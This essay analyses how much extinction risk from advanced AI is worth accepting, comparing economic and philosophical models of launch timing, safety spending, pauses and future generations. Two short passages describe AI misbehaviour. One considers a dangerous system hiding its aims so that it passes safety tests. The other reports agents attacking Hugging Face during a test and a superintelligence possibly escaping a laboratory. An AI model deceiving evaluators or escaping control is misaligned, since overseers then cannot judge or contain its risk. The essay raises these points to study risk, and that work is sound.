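An AI that can speed up science might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%. Almost all of the increase comes from longer lives, since the cutoff would still be about 26% if AI halved the death rate and growth stayed at 2%.

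Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so one can directly offset the other. Money first has to be turned into wellbeing, and the ceiling limits how much wellbeing it can add. If all years counted equally, a 50% chance of living 200 years would be as good as a certainty of living 100, so doubling everyone's life would justify a 50% risk. The cutoffs in the table are lower because the extra years come late and the model gives later years less weight.

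The 29% cutoff assumes a very large medical success, with AI halving the death rate. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, life expectancy would rise from 100 to 111 years and the cutoff would be about 10%. The model also assumes that medicine makes no progress without AI. If ordinary research would have brought the death rate down to 0.8%, the cutoff would fall from 29% to about 21%. It would fall further if people could get most of the cures from AI systems too limited to threaten anyone.

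Another simplification, which has the opposite effect, is that everyone in the model has the same chance of dying each year whatever their age, so even an 80-year-old can expect another 100 years. People with less time left have less to lose and could gain proportionally more. Someone who expects 40 more years has a death rate of 2.5%, and halving it would give a cutoff of about 40%.

In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. When he gives later years more weight, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because everyone born later lives longer too.

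That 91% depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Jones chose the discounting so that wellbeing loses 0.05% of its weight each year with AI and 0.55% without it. The future with AI therefore counts for about eleven times as much, which gives 1 − 1/11, or 91%. Part of the difference comes from population growth, since the model keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones gets 50%.

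### A 10% chance that everyone dies

An individual has the same 10% chance of dying whether there is a 10% chance that everyone dies or a disaster is certain to kill a random tenth of the population. Jones's planner adds up individuals' interests, so it treats the two cases as equally bad. Jones points out that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. Survivors of the disaster that kills a tenth could raise children and rebuild, which would be impossible after extinction.

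If the end of humanity is a loss in itself, as large as the deaths of everyone in the model, then extinction is twice as bad as the model assumes. Each cutoff then roughly halves, from 4.9% to about 2.4% and from 29% to about 14.5%. If extinction is ten times as bad as the model assumes, the cutoffs fall to roughly a tenth of their original values.

The value of a statistical life can't settle how much risk is worth taking, because it comes from choices about small risks to individuals. Those choices are also weak evidence about large risks. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death could not pay $2.9 million to avoid a 29% chance, and we don't know from their behaviour how they would feel about such a gamble.

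The model also has only two outcomes: survival with all the benefits, or immediate death for everyone. It excludes a permanent dictatorship and a world where people live comfortably but have no control over their future. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### Why another model gives 0.28%

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, two economists, reach a far more cautious answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year, three times Jones's figure, and that γ is 1.5, which should make a planner more willing to gamble than γ = 2. Yet their planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper prints this as 0.0028%.)

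Their planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI takes over. This is the same result, because they discount the future by 3% a year. Everything after year 196 therefore makes up about 0.28% of the total value, and losing all of it is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. If the risk kept growing as people consumed more, their planner would never go ahead.

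Jones's cutoffs are much higher than Growiec and Prettner's mainly because the two models assume different values for a year of life. Jones sets the value of a year at six years' consumption, to match what people pay to avoid risks. Growiec and Prettner instead set wellbeing to zero at the lowest consumption a person can survive on, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Their model also leaves out any gain from longer lives, but Jones's cutoffs are much higher even without that gain.

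With γ = 1.5, wellbeing is then already at 99.5% of its ceiling, so even infinite wealth could add only the remaining 0.5%. A year of life works out to be worth about 430 years of consumption. At $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million, while the figures American agencies use imply about $250,000.

Using Jones's figure of six in their model, with nothing else changed, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. This one assumption accounts for nearly all of the disagreement, and Jones has better evidence for his version. One 47,000th of what an average American consumes is less than a dollar a year, and nobody could survive on that.

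The 0.28% could still be right for another reason. Someone who accepts Jones's value of life would reach it if they thought extinction was more than 50 times as bad as the loss of the lives in the model. Many people who count future generations think it is at least that bad. Growiec and Prettner also argue that humanity should perhaps be more averse to extinction than each person is to death, because people who die can leave descendants. They suggest representing this with a higher discount rate, but when the risk is immediate, a higher rate makes more risk acceptable. In their results for 30% growth, raising the rate from 1% to 3% increases the acceptable risk from 0.22% to 0.28%.

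Both models also have a single planner who weighs everyone's interests. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the real decision. These people seem unusually willing to take existential risks and may feel forced to by rivals. Growiec and Prettner suggest a lower γ describes this situation better. With γ = 1 and their other assumptions unchanged, the cutoff is 45%. With γ = 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Calculating how much risk humanity should accept therefore doesn't predict how much these decision-makers will take.

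### What to pay to lower the risk

Even if companies are going to build advanced AI, governments can pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with a simple calculation. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP, which is about $85,000 per person. Spread over twenty years, it comes to between 5% and 6% of GDP a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

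Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid it. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount, and he accepts that the analogy has many limits. But the response to Covid-19 shows that rich countries have given up a lot to reduce a risk smaller than 1%.

The best amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

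Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, safety work could remove anywhere from none to all of it, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and spending would have done little to reduce it. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

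These results, from the March 2025 version, don't fit the simple calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 a person. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth only about $33,000 a person. The model appears to count the cost of the spending once rather than in each of the ten years. If we count it every year, the best amount in the main case is zero, and 15.8% of GDP is the best amount for a risk of 10%, not 1%. It would also no longer be true that most scenarios justify spending 1% of GDP.

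Safety work could still be a good investment. Spending 1% of GDP on it for one year would cost $850 a person, and would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.0085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.9915%. Jones's main case assumes that the first 1% of GDP achieves less than half that reduction. That assumption isn't based on data, and the first projects funded could be much more effective than the average.

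Actual spending has been tiny by comparison. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending would have been worthwhile for Americans alone if it lowered each American's risk of death by about one in 67 million. There is a strong case for spending more even without the model's larger figures.

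Growiec and Prettner ask how much their planner would pay to eliminate the risk. With γ = 1, which they consider a conservative assumption, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But 87.5% is the most the planner would pay for a guarantee, and no guarantee is available. How much to spend on research that might fail is a separate question, and they don't model how much that spending would reduce the risk.

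Spending on safety can also make it worthwhile to go ahead. With γ = 2 and no gain in life expectancy, a planner facing an 8% risk should refuse Jones's 10% growth. If safety work cut the risk to 4%, the planner should accept it, as long as the work cost less than the net gain. Jones's 2025 paper leaves out the option of refusing because it assumes someone will build the AI. The remaining 0.67% risk in its main case is below every cutoff in the table above, but more than twice Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%.

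## Launching now or waiting for safer systems

A risk below one of Jones's cutoffs means only that using advanced AI now is better than never using it. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting can be better than either. Suppose a doctor offers the earlier patient, who has 40 years left and could gain 10, a drug with a 15% risk of death. This is below the 20% cutoff, and taking the drug gains 2.5 years on average. But if a version with a 5% risk comes out next year, waiting for it gains about 7 years.

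Waiting for a safer AI system is also risky, because something else might kill people before it arrives. The best time to launch depends on how quickly the systems become safer and how dangerous it is to wait.

### State risk and transition risk

Humanity's yearly chance of dying out in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as people stay in a vulnerable condition. The chance that a newly launched superintelligence turns out to be misaligned is a transition risk, which people take once, when they leave that condition. If an aligned superintelligence would protect people from the other dangers, launching it means taking the transition risk to end the state risk.

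Binder published a simple model of this trade-off in 2021, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists among the forerunners of his own. Let λ be the yearly rate at which other dangers would drive humanity extinct, p the risk of extinction if someone launches superintelligence, and α the yearly rate at which safety research lowers p. If p₀ is the launch risk today, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and a launch in year t is

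P(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − p₀e^(−αt)).

The first factor is the chance of lasting until year t, and the second is the chance that the launch then goes well. Each extra year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about αp. It also costs about λ(1 − p), because dying out during the wait only makes a difference if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain and the cost are equal:

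αp = λ(1 − p), so p* = λ/(λ + α).

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch when the launch risk reaches about 1%. Starting from a launch risk of 20%, this takes 30 years. Other dangers would add about 3% over that time, so the total risk of extinction would be about 4%, compared with 20% for launching immediately. If the background risk is 1% a year, the cutoff rises to about 9%, the wait falls to eight years, and the total risk is 16%.

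In this model, humanity should always launch eventually, however slowly the risk of launching falls. A constant background risk makes extinction certain in the end, so even a small chance of success is better than none. This conclusion assumes that only superintelligence can lower the background risk. Treaties or better vaccines might also lower it, which would weaken the case for launching.

A government cares about its own survival as well as humanity's, so it might use a higher λ. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch at a risk of 9%, even if humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Binder infers that sharing a safety technique could increase existential risk. If the technique lowered the launch risk from 12% to 8%, this government would launch at once. But without the technique, steady safety progress would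 have lowered the risk to 9% within three years, and the government would have launched then. So the technique increases the risk only if the government would otherwise have changed its mind or been stopped during those three years.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Bostrom argues that people alive today could gain so much from superintelligence that even a high risk may be worth taking. The paper surprised many people who had followed his work on preventing existential catastrophe.

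Other writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe. He compares it instead to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. About 170,000 people die every day, and unless medicine changes radically, nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

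The surgery comparison fits each individual's survival but not humanity's, because new people are born as others die. If the background risk to humanity is 0.1% a year, refusing to launch is nearly as safe for humanity as refusing to play roulette. The surgery comparison also leaves out that a patient decides only for themselves, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

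(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The general formula also accounts for quality of life, so if each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year is now, the cutoff would be 67%.

When a reader objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that the calculation isn't meant to show that such a risk is "acceptable", and that describing it this way could be highly misleading. It shows only what would raise life expectancy under these assumptions. However, the paper's table of these cutoffs is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes the misreading easy. The 97% figure also applies only if there is no chance to wait.

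### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom next lets the launch risk fall over time. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and the aim is to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. The appendix gives the best launch date, and substituting this date into the formula for the launch risk gives

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + α).

With 40 years left to live, the annual risk of death m₀ is 2.5%, and with 1,400 years left, m₁ is about 0.07%. If safety research lowers the launch risk by 10% a year, people should launch once that risk has fallen to about 19%. The option of waiting therefore lowers the cutoff from 97% to 19%, with the same benefits and ethical assumptions.

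The table gives the results of this formula for other rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is 20% today | Wait if risk is 50% today | Wait if risk is 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
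| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The paper recommends the longest waits when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, it soon makes the launch safe, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. So a pessimist about alignment research may want to launch sooner than an optimist. Häggström's recent essay *Full speed ahead!* points out that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately even at a risk of 95%. It does so if safety research achieves nothing, since waiting then has no benefit.

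Binder's cutoff was λ/(λ + α), so the two formulas have almost the same form. If m₁ were zero, they would differ only in whether the hazard is human extinction or an individual's death. Setting λ to 2.5% in Binder's formula gives a cutoff of 20%, and setting it to 0.1% gives 1%. Nearly all of the gap between Bostrom's 19% and Binder's 1% therefore comes from the choice of hazard. Binder counts only events that would end humanity, while Bostrom also counts every ordinary death before the launch as a loss that superintelligence could have prevented.

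Bostrom's model assumes a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which is too high for decisions about the next few years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model uses 2.5% because it gives everyone the same yearly risk of death whatever their age, and a constant 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people are young enough to survive a decade of waiting. With a death rate of 0.8%, the cutoff is about 7% rather than 19%. The cutoff would rise as the people alive today grew older, but someone starting from a risk of 50% should still wait several years longer than the table shows.

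### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Discounting the future by 3% a year reduces the value of living for centuries but barely changes the loss from dying soon, so it favours waiting. With safety progress of 10% a year, discounting lowers the cutoff from 19% to 15%.

If superintelligence also makes life better, waiting delays that improvement. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

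| Assumptions | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, same quality of life | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting, same quality of life | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 32% | 4.1 years |
| 3% discounting, life infinitely good | 34% | 3.6 years |

Discounting thus favours waiting if life after the launch is only longer, but it favours launching earlier if life is also twice as good, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Without discounting, the cutoff would stay close to 19% however good life became.

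If the choice were between launching now and never launching, an infinitely good future would justify any risk short of certain death. The cutoff in the last row is only 34% because people who wait can still have that future, unless they die first. When the risk of launching is above 34%, the safety gained by waiting a year outweighs the chance of dying during that year. A very large benefit is therefore a reason to maximise the chance of getting it, which may mean waiting.

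A person might also value an extra decade more if they have 30 years left than if they have 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a risk-aversion parameter (γ) of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value lifespan. It applies to years of life, whereas γ in Jones's model applies to consumption. With this adjustment, the planner waits somewhat longer, but the results change little overall. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to about 93%.

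That may be too little risk aversion. Bostrom says few people would take a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. With γ at 0.26, a person should accept a 40% chance of death for the same gain. Anyone who would refuse a 10% chance of death is much more risk-averse than this and would want to wait much longer for a safer launch. The 0.26 figure is based on studies that didn't cover 1,400-year lifespans, so we have little evidence on which value to use.

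### Who would want to launch early

The best launch date also varies from person to person. With safety progress of 10% a year, the basic formula gives a cutoff of about 48% for someone with 10 years left to live and about 13% for someone with 60. As in Jones's model, people with less time left or less money should accept more risk. Here older people have a further reason to prefer an early launch, because they are less likely to live long enough to benefit from a safer one.

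Many ethical views give extra weight to the interests of the worst off. Bostrom argues that this usually favours an earlier launch, because people with little time left are badly off in an important respect. On an opposing view, which he calls the "full cup", a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. The young then have a stronger claim to protection from a dangerous launch, so the best launch date is later.

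Bostrom rejects the full cup view because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but weak evidence of how much risk they would take to live for centuries. People so reluctant to lose a month might also be reluctant to gamble a year.

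Concern for relatives can also shift these preferences. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

### A short pause before deployment

So far, safety has improved at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use its abilities in their work. In his scenarios, the risk first falls at a rate of 70% a year for a few weeks or months, then by 25% over about a year, later by 5% or 10% a year, and eventually by only 2% a year.

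A short pause makes sense if safety improves quickly at first and then more slowly, because the cutoff, the highest risk at which people should launch, rises as progress slows. According to the basic formula, the cutoff is 2% while safety is improving by 70% a year, 8% when the rate is 25%, and 32% when it is 5%. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and safety improves at the 70% rate for three months and the 25% rate for the next year. The risk falls to about 15% after three months and about 11% after 15 months. Both are above the cutoff that applies at the time, so waiting is worthwhile. Progress then slows to 5% a year, and the pause should end because 11% is well below the new cutoff of 32%.

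The same example can be worked out in lives. About 78 million people would die of ordinary causes during the 15-month pause, but the pause would lower the risk to everyone by 9 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving about 700 million people. If the risk then fell by only 5% a year, pausing for another year would save the equivalent of about 45 million people, while about 55 million would die whom a successful launch could have saved. If the risk were still falling by 10% a year, the extra year would save the equivalent of almost 90 million, and the pause should continue. So even counting only people alive now, how long the pause should last depends on how quickly the easy safety gains run out, which nobody knows yet.

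Bostrom also lets the planner speed up development to reach this productive stage sooner. In one scenario where the system would otherwise take five years to arrive, the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But racing to build the system will probably make it harder to pause before deploying it, because the companies will have close competitors and each will worry that the others will deploy first if it pauses.

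The case for waiting also depends on what happens during the pause. If nearly finished systems help people make bioweapons or destabilise governments, waiting becomes more dangerous. An effective treatment for ageing would make it less so. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them would still be alive.

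### Deciding by test results

A planner who fixes the launch date in advance can't respond to what people later learn about the system. Bostrom therefore adds a version with safety tests. The planner initially considers launch risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk.

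The average risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test. Safer versions of the system are more likely to pass, so a pass lowers the average to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. In Bostrom's scenarios, this usually means an expected delay of no more than a year or two, unless the system turns out to be very dangerous.

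The model assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often. But a system that knows it is being tested could hide its aims, so more dangerous systems might fail less often. Many alignment researchers worry about this possibility most. If such a system almost always passed, a pass would barely lower the estimated risk. Testing also helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a bad result, as Bostrom notes.

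### How pauses can go wrong

In the models, a planner can simply choose the launch date, but Bostrom warns that a real pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Development could move to secret military programmes or less careful countries. If computers and algorithms kept improving during the pause, lifting it could cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI ability. Enforcing a worldwide pause might require a powerful surveillance system, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

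He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on safety work. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, so no company could pause for the 15 months in the example above without falling behind. A pause longer than that lead would need cooperation. For example, he mentions that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that the main data centres are idle.

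Critics found this part of the paper one-sided. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the failures he lists, and his list of possible benefits from calls for a pause is much shorter. Racing also has dangers, such as releasing a system before the tests are finished. The list of failures is useful for designing a pause, but it can't show that pausing is worse than continuing. Bostrom says the paper doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

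### Whether only existing people count

The most common criticism concerns the paper's person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist regardless of the decision. An impersonal view also counts lives that may come to exist. Häggström finds the restriction striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade people that the far future matters enormously. He also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Readers may conclude that humanity should hurry, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one ethical view.

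Bostrom answered similar complaints in an online discussion of the paper. He said he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it out because the paper was already long. He also pointed out that the title mentions "existing people".

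The critics are right that the paper's most quotable lines leave out its restriction to one ethical view, although the paper states that restriction clearly and studying one view at a time is normal in philosophy. Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog, reprinted the abstract in its post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". It mentions the person-affecting stance in the sentence before, but few general readers would know how much the conclusion depends on it.

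Very little concern for the future is enough to change the result. One reader recalculated the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. For a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this method extends the wait from 9 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. The change is large because life expectancy varies little between launch dates close to the best one, so existing people can make future generations much safer by giving up a modest amount of their own life expectancy.

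The same reader based a moral objection on one of the paper's footnotes, which says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. Like Jones's planner, the model therefore gives the same value to a 19% chance that everyone dies and to a launch that is certain to kill a random 19% of people and give the rest very long lives. Most people would find the second option horrifying, but the first seems worse to anyone who cares about future generations.

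Bostrom replied that killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress isn't, even if the expected results were the same. He added that the lottery would produce very unequal outcomes, which some people consider bad in itself. These are good reasons not to treat the two cases as identical, and they are also reasons to think that life expectancy alone can't show which risks are acceptable.

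### What existing people want

A person-affecting view can consider what existing people want to happen after their deaths, as well as how long and how well they live. Many would be horrified by the end of humanity even if they lost nothing personally. Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper mostly leaves out such preferences. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom never mentions whether people would have to consent.

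In the online discussion, a critic wrote that society shouldn't base its decisions on the person-affecting view. Bostrom replied that governments and voters do much more for current citizens than for people who might live thousands of years from now. Another participant argued that low birth rates and weak action on climate change are further evidence that society puts current people first. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out as long as everyone alive is happy.

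The critic's distinction matters here because someone who won't pay much to make the year 3000 slightly richer might still pay a lot to make sure that people are alive then. Government spending on the distant future can't show how much people care about humanity's survival, but the calculation above shows that this concern wouldn't have to be large to make a long wait worthwhile.

### The medical gains

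With safety progress of 10% a year, increasing life expectancy after the launch from 1,400 years to a million raises the cutoff only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The formula therefore doesn't support the suspicion of some readers that Bostrom picked 1,400 years to get the result he wanted, or one reader's expectation that a million-year lifespan would favour launching immediately in nearly every case. The cutoff changes more when life expectancy is much shorter, falling to 15% at 200 years and 6% at 60.

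Critics' stronger objection, which also applies to Jones's model, is that ordinary research or more limited AI might slow ageing too. Bostrom shows how such a breakthrough would change the best launch date but doesn't estimate how likely it is. If other research gave people 100 more years on average instead of 40, the cutoff would fall from 19% to 8%. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, though he noted that progress has been slow so far.

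The model also assumes that a successful launch helps everyone and a failed one kills everyone. Some readers feared that a few powerful people would control the technology and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad for people as a successful one is good, the cutoff would fall by about half, from 19% to about 9%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, in which case the highest acceptable probability of misalignment would be higher than the cutoff for extinction.

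### The safety gains

Every cutoff in these models depends on how quickly waiting makes a launch safer. Neither Binder nor Bostrom has data on this, so they choose rates to show how the result changes. Progress on today's systems gives some guidance, but it may not carry over to systems that people can't reliably check. The rate also depends partly on how much money and effort go into safety during the wait, because a pause without useful research wouldn't save any lives.

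The models also assume that the risk comes at launch and that people can safely study a finished system before then, which may be wrong. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had chosen to release them for that purpose, and a superintelligence might escape from a laboratory in a similar way. If the system is already dangerous while researchers are studying it, some of the transition risk comes before the pause begins, so pausing can't remove it. Researchers would then have to do some of the work before anyone builds the system, even if the work is slower at that stage, which would weaken the case for hurrying to build it.

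## Future generations, tiny probabilities and cautious decision rules

In calculating their cutoffs and launch dates, Jones and Bostrom give little or no weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and they rank choices by expected value. Someone who rejects either assumption may wait or stop where Jones or Bostrom would launch, or occasionally launch where they would wait or stop.

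### Killing 99% of people and killing everyone

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. The second war kills only about 1% more people, but Parfit thought it many times worse, because after the first war humanity could recover and might flourish for billions of years. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, mentions other losses that come only with extinction, such as the end of every culture and family.

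Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that if 10 billion people could live around each of the 10 trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

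The argument assumes that extra good lives keep adding value however many there already are, and that lives in the distant future count about as much as lives today. It doesn't require utilitarianism. People who hold a person-affecting view reject the argument, and Bostrom noted in 2003 that they have to balance safety against speed, as he does in his 2026 paper.

### Why counting future lives usually lowers the cutoff

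Suppose the remaining lives of everyone alive today are worth 1 unit, all later lives together are worth 99, and advanced AI would double the first value. If we count only people alive today, the cutoff for acceptable risk is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. If we count everyone, it is 1 − 100/101, or about 1%, because the gain is still 1 unit but the possible loss is now 100.

This assumes that AI does nothing for later generations. If it doubled the value of their lives too, the cutoff would be 1 − 100/200, which is 50% again. So counting future people lowers the cutoff only if they have less to gain from the launch, relative to what they could lose, than people alive today. That is usually reasonable to assume. If humanity survives, people born in 500 years will probably get the technology whether it launches this decade or in fifty years, but they will never exist if the launch kills everyone.

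### A future that is short anyway

Thorstad objects that the future may be worth much less than Bostrom supposes, precisely because existential risk is high. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century of human existence has the same value v, and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r.

If the extinction risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries, but at 20% it is worth only four, because humanity will probably die out before long even if it survives this century.

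In this model, halving the risk in the present century is worth half a century of human existence, whatever the initial risk. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Adding one percentage point to this century's risk loses 0.01v/r. That is equivalent to five years of human existence if humanity otherwise faces a 20% risk in every century, and 1,000 years if it faces 0.1%. Both losses are far below Bostrom's figure of 10 million years.

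If the future improves over time, cutting risk is worth more, and it is still worth more when the risk is lower. If a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century. When the risk is 0.2% per century, the same cut is worth almost 50,000 times the value of the present century.

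Many people who think the current risk is high reply that it won't stay high. On this view, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself before learning to manage that power, and will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his table and formula give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, they have a 64% chance of surviving and should work hard to improve those odds. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

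Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Thorstad answers that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the risk, and that safety research can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

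This is a good argument against assuming an enormous future, but it depends on being fairly confident that the risk will stay high. Suppose permanent risks of 20% and 0.1% a century are equally likely. Surviving this century is worth five centuries in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so the average is about 500, and nearly all of it comes from the low-risk case. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, makes the same point about two published estimates of the yearly risk that differ by a factor of at least ten. Averaging them properly gives a result much closer to what the lower estimate implies.

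### When AI would remove the other risks

*High risk, low reward* deliberately leaves out the possibility that advanced AI ends the dangerous period, for example by preventing wars and engineered pandemics. If AI does end it, counting future generations can raise the cutoff enormously.

Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk in every century without advanced AI, and a successful launch would permanently lower it to 0.1%. Humanity could then expect to survive four more centuries without AI and 999 with it, so the highest acceptable launch risk is 1 − 4/999, or 99.6%. Like Bostrom's 97%, this cutoff applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. A risk of 20% a century is only about 0.2% a year, so waiting a few years would be fairly safe. If safety research lowered the launch risk by 10% a year, the best choice under Binder's formula would be to wait until it had fallen to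 about 2%.

Caring about the distant future is a strong reason not to hurry, but it is a reason never to build advanced AI only if humanity could survive for a long time without it. Someone who wants a permanent ban for this reason needs to believe that the other risks to humanity's survival are low, or that people can lower them without advanced AI.

### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Maximizing expected value leads to strange conclusions when the possible stakes are unlimited. In Yudkowsky's story of Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. Someone might give this threat a one in a trillion trillion chance of being real. If the stranger threatens a trillion trillion trillion people, the expected loss is still a trillion lives, and he can name a larger number if that isn't enough. Someone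 maximizing expected value would therefore pay him.

Some arguments about existential risk multiply a tiny probability by a huge number of lives. Bostrom estimates that our supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. On that figure, reducing extinction risk by one in a billion billion would save 100,000 lives in expectation, so a project with almost no chance of making a difference could seem better than a hospital.

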